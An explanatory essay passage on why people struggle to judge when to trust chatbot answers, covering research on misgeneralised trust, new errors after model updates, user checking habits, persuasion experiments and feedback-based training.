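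These are sensible ways to judge a student, but they are unreliable for language models. Some participants became more confident that Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, could do a basic sum after seeing that it had solved an economics problem about income and saving. It got the sum wrong. The same model kept track of which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one.

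This kind of generalising can make a more capable model riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 on each kind of calculus. The user sees that the first model can't do calculus and gives it only the arithmetic, so every answer is right. The second model gets some hard calculus right, so the user gives it everything and receives 20 more right answers and 20 wrong ones. The user is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

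To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on whether people were predicted to expect success on the questions the model got right and failure on the ones it got wrong. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, for users willing to rely on a model they thought had at least a 50% chance of being right, but lowest for users who wanted to be 99% sure.

The second result has received more attention than it warrants, because the eight scores for cautious users all fell between 0.379 and 0.392. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 lost its clear advantage when mistakes had serious consequences than that it became a worse choice. The scores also rely on simulated beliefs after a single example, while regular users see hundreds of answers. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to predict.

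### When an update moves the errors

Even a user who has learned where a model fails may have to start again after an update. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year, she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so she now trusts it on the patients where she shouldn't.

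The researchers tested this with an online game. Players inspected boxes with the help of an AI named Marvin, which judged whether each one was defective. A player who accepted Marvin's judgment earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could also have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every judgment also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on boxes that were both blue and square.

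They did discover it, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that people can learn which answers to reject. But conditions were ideal, because players could see the features that mattered and learned the result after every box. They also learned more easily when the pattern involved fewer features and had no random element.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If it made no new kinds of error, for instance if it now failed only on small blue squares, players earned more than they would have without the update. If it failed on boxes the old one had judged correctly, they earned less than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

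The payments show how that can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 boxes are blue squares, and the old Marvin is wrong on all of those and right on the rest. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 judgments and earns $3.20. The new Marvin makes only 15 errors per 100 boxes, but none of them are on blue squares. A player who still rejects its judgments on blue squares accepts 65 right judgments and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. This is the worst case. Players could recover by learning the new pattern, but they needed feedback to do so.

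Marvin was a simulation, but later research found that updates to language models also introduce new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes several updates, including the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, in which the new version failed on cases the old one had handled correctly. This happened more often when the overall improvement was small. The problem looked especially common in summarising, partly because the researchers counted any drop in a summary's score as a failure.

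*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found the same thing in small models from several developers. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each older version had solved between 121 and 296 of those analysed, and its successor failed on 17 to 40 of the ones it had solved.

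Sheng and Lu also looked for a way to predict which answers would get worse. They could compare the old and new versions directly and inspect each model's probabilities and, in some cases, its internal workings, but no single signal worked best across all tasks and updates. ChatGPT's users have less information, because they see only the text of the new version's answer. The study covered only models small enough to run on a single powerful computer, and the rate of new errors in the largest models could be quite different.

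Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors when they retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues did this with their prediction programs, and often made the new version more consistent with the old one while losing little accuracy. A hospital may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate model if its doctors have spent a year learning how the old one fails, but that tradeoff makes less sense for a chatbot whose users never learned its weaknesses.

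### The learning loop in everyday use

Outside experiments, people do think that they learn from experience. In their 2025 study of 192 people, Ryser and colleagues describe this as a loop, adapted from work by the communication researcher Bernd Blöbaum:

1. The user has a goal and some expectation of what the chatbot can do.
2. The user decides whether to trust it for this purpose.
3. The user acts on that decision.
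4. The user evaluates the result, which changes what they expect next time.

The stakes and what people already know about the subject and about chatbots affect how they decide which answers to rely on. One participant was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would matter more, if they knew less about the subject, or if the answer seemed illogical. Another went back to "normal 'googling'" after learning about hallucinations. In all, 38% of participants said they always checked answers, 51% said they checked some, and 11% said they checked none.

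The loop plausibly describes how careful users behave, but the study didn't test whether it makes them better at judging answers. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't track changes in trust or compare those changes with the accuracy of the answers. Some respondents who claimed to check everything also admitted elsewhere to accepting the chatbot's summaries without question.

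The weak point is the fourth step. In the experiments without feedback, people went through the whole loop five times and learned nothing useful about the adviser, because they could not find out how its advice had turned out. A user who accepts a wrong answer and never discovers the mistake will count it as a success and trust the chatbot more as a result.

Ryser and colleagues add intuition to the loop because several people said they checked an answer if it felt wrong. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct", one wrote. The researchers recommend using intuition when checking isn't possible, but warn that it can create false confidence. The warning deserves more weight than the recommendation. Gut instinct can catch an absurd answer, but Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judging answers by their text alone did only slightly better than chance.

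### Expertise and answering first

In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, three with students and one with adults, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more of those questions correctly at the start but were no harder to talk out of their answers. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so the result applies more to people who have taken a course or two than to physicists.

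Being sure of a correct answer helped more. Across the experiments, when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the models were about equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. When people were 90% confident, the models were about 17 percentage points less persuasive when arguing for a falsehood. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

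People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were also somewhat harder to persuade. In the student experiments, scoring one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about this lowered the chance of being persuaded by about four points, a small effect compared with that of feedback.

Another idea is to have people answer a question themselves before they see the chatbot's answer. This can't be a complete solution, because every participant in these experiments answered first, and in the second experiment about nine in ten still changed their answer on the last question. The experiments had no comparison group that didn't answer first, so they can't show whether answering first helped a little.

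Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment that predates ChatGPT and used a simulated AI. They tried several designs that made people think before accepting a recommendation, including one that asked for their own answer first. The designs reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective ones least, and those who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most.

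Answering first should be most useful to people who know the subject, because a disagreement then means more. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of two-choice questions right, and the user's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. The user answers first, then checks the chatbot's answer only if the two disagree:

| | User right 60% of the time | User right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked, out of 100 | 42 | 18 |
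| Chatbot's errors caught, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Chance the chatbot is right when they disagree | 86% | 50% |

The less knowledgeable user does more than twice as much checking as the expert and catches fewer errors. When that user and the chatbot disagree, the chatbot is still probably right, so switching to its answer without checking would be reasonable. The expert has much more reason to check. In practice the benefit would be smaller for both, because people and chatbots tend to get the same questions wrong.

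### Training and prompt feedback

When Ryser and colleagues asked people how to deal with hallucinations, 18% suggested training, guidelines or rules for users. Training that only teaches people that chatbots make mistakes probably won't help much, since most of these participants already knew that.

The box game suggests a better way to train users. Players judged dozens of examples and learned the result after each one. An employer could do something similar with a chatbot's real answers to questions from the employer's field. Tax advisers, for instance, might judge 100 old answers about tax law, learning after each one whether it was correct and, if not, what was wrong. The employer would then test them on new answers, counting both the right ones they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. If it counted only the rejections, people who had merely become more suspicious would seem to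 have improved.

Such training would still work only if people could recognise the chatbot's weaknesses. If its errors are scattered almost at random through a topic, even perfect training can teach users only the average error rate for that topic. An update could also make the lessons out of date, so the test would need repeating with each new version.

Feedback given promptly has the strongest evidence, and it works quickly. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants sided with the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the adviser that was right half the time, the share fell from 77% to 54%. Feedback combined with payment also helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers.

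Programmers get this kind of feedback whenever they run the code. The results of advice about a diet or an investment may take years to appear, and by then it will be hard to tell how much the advice contributed. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never get a clear answer.

Groups can collect feedback much faster than individuals. One person would need months to check 180 answers, but 45 colleagues could check four each, provided they used the same version of the chatbot for similar work. They would have to record the correct answers as well as the mistakes, since they couldn't calculate an error rate from a list of mistakes. They would also have to be open about using AI, which many employees aren't.

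A shared record would be most useful if it included the topic and type of each error. If colleagues knew that nearly all the errors involved recent changes to tax law, for example, they could check answers on that topic and spend less time on the rest. A low overall error rate on its own would mostly encourage people to accept whatever the chatbot told them, as feedback did for the students whose adviser had always been right.
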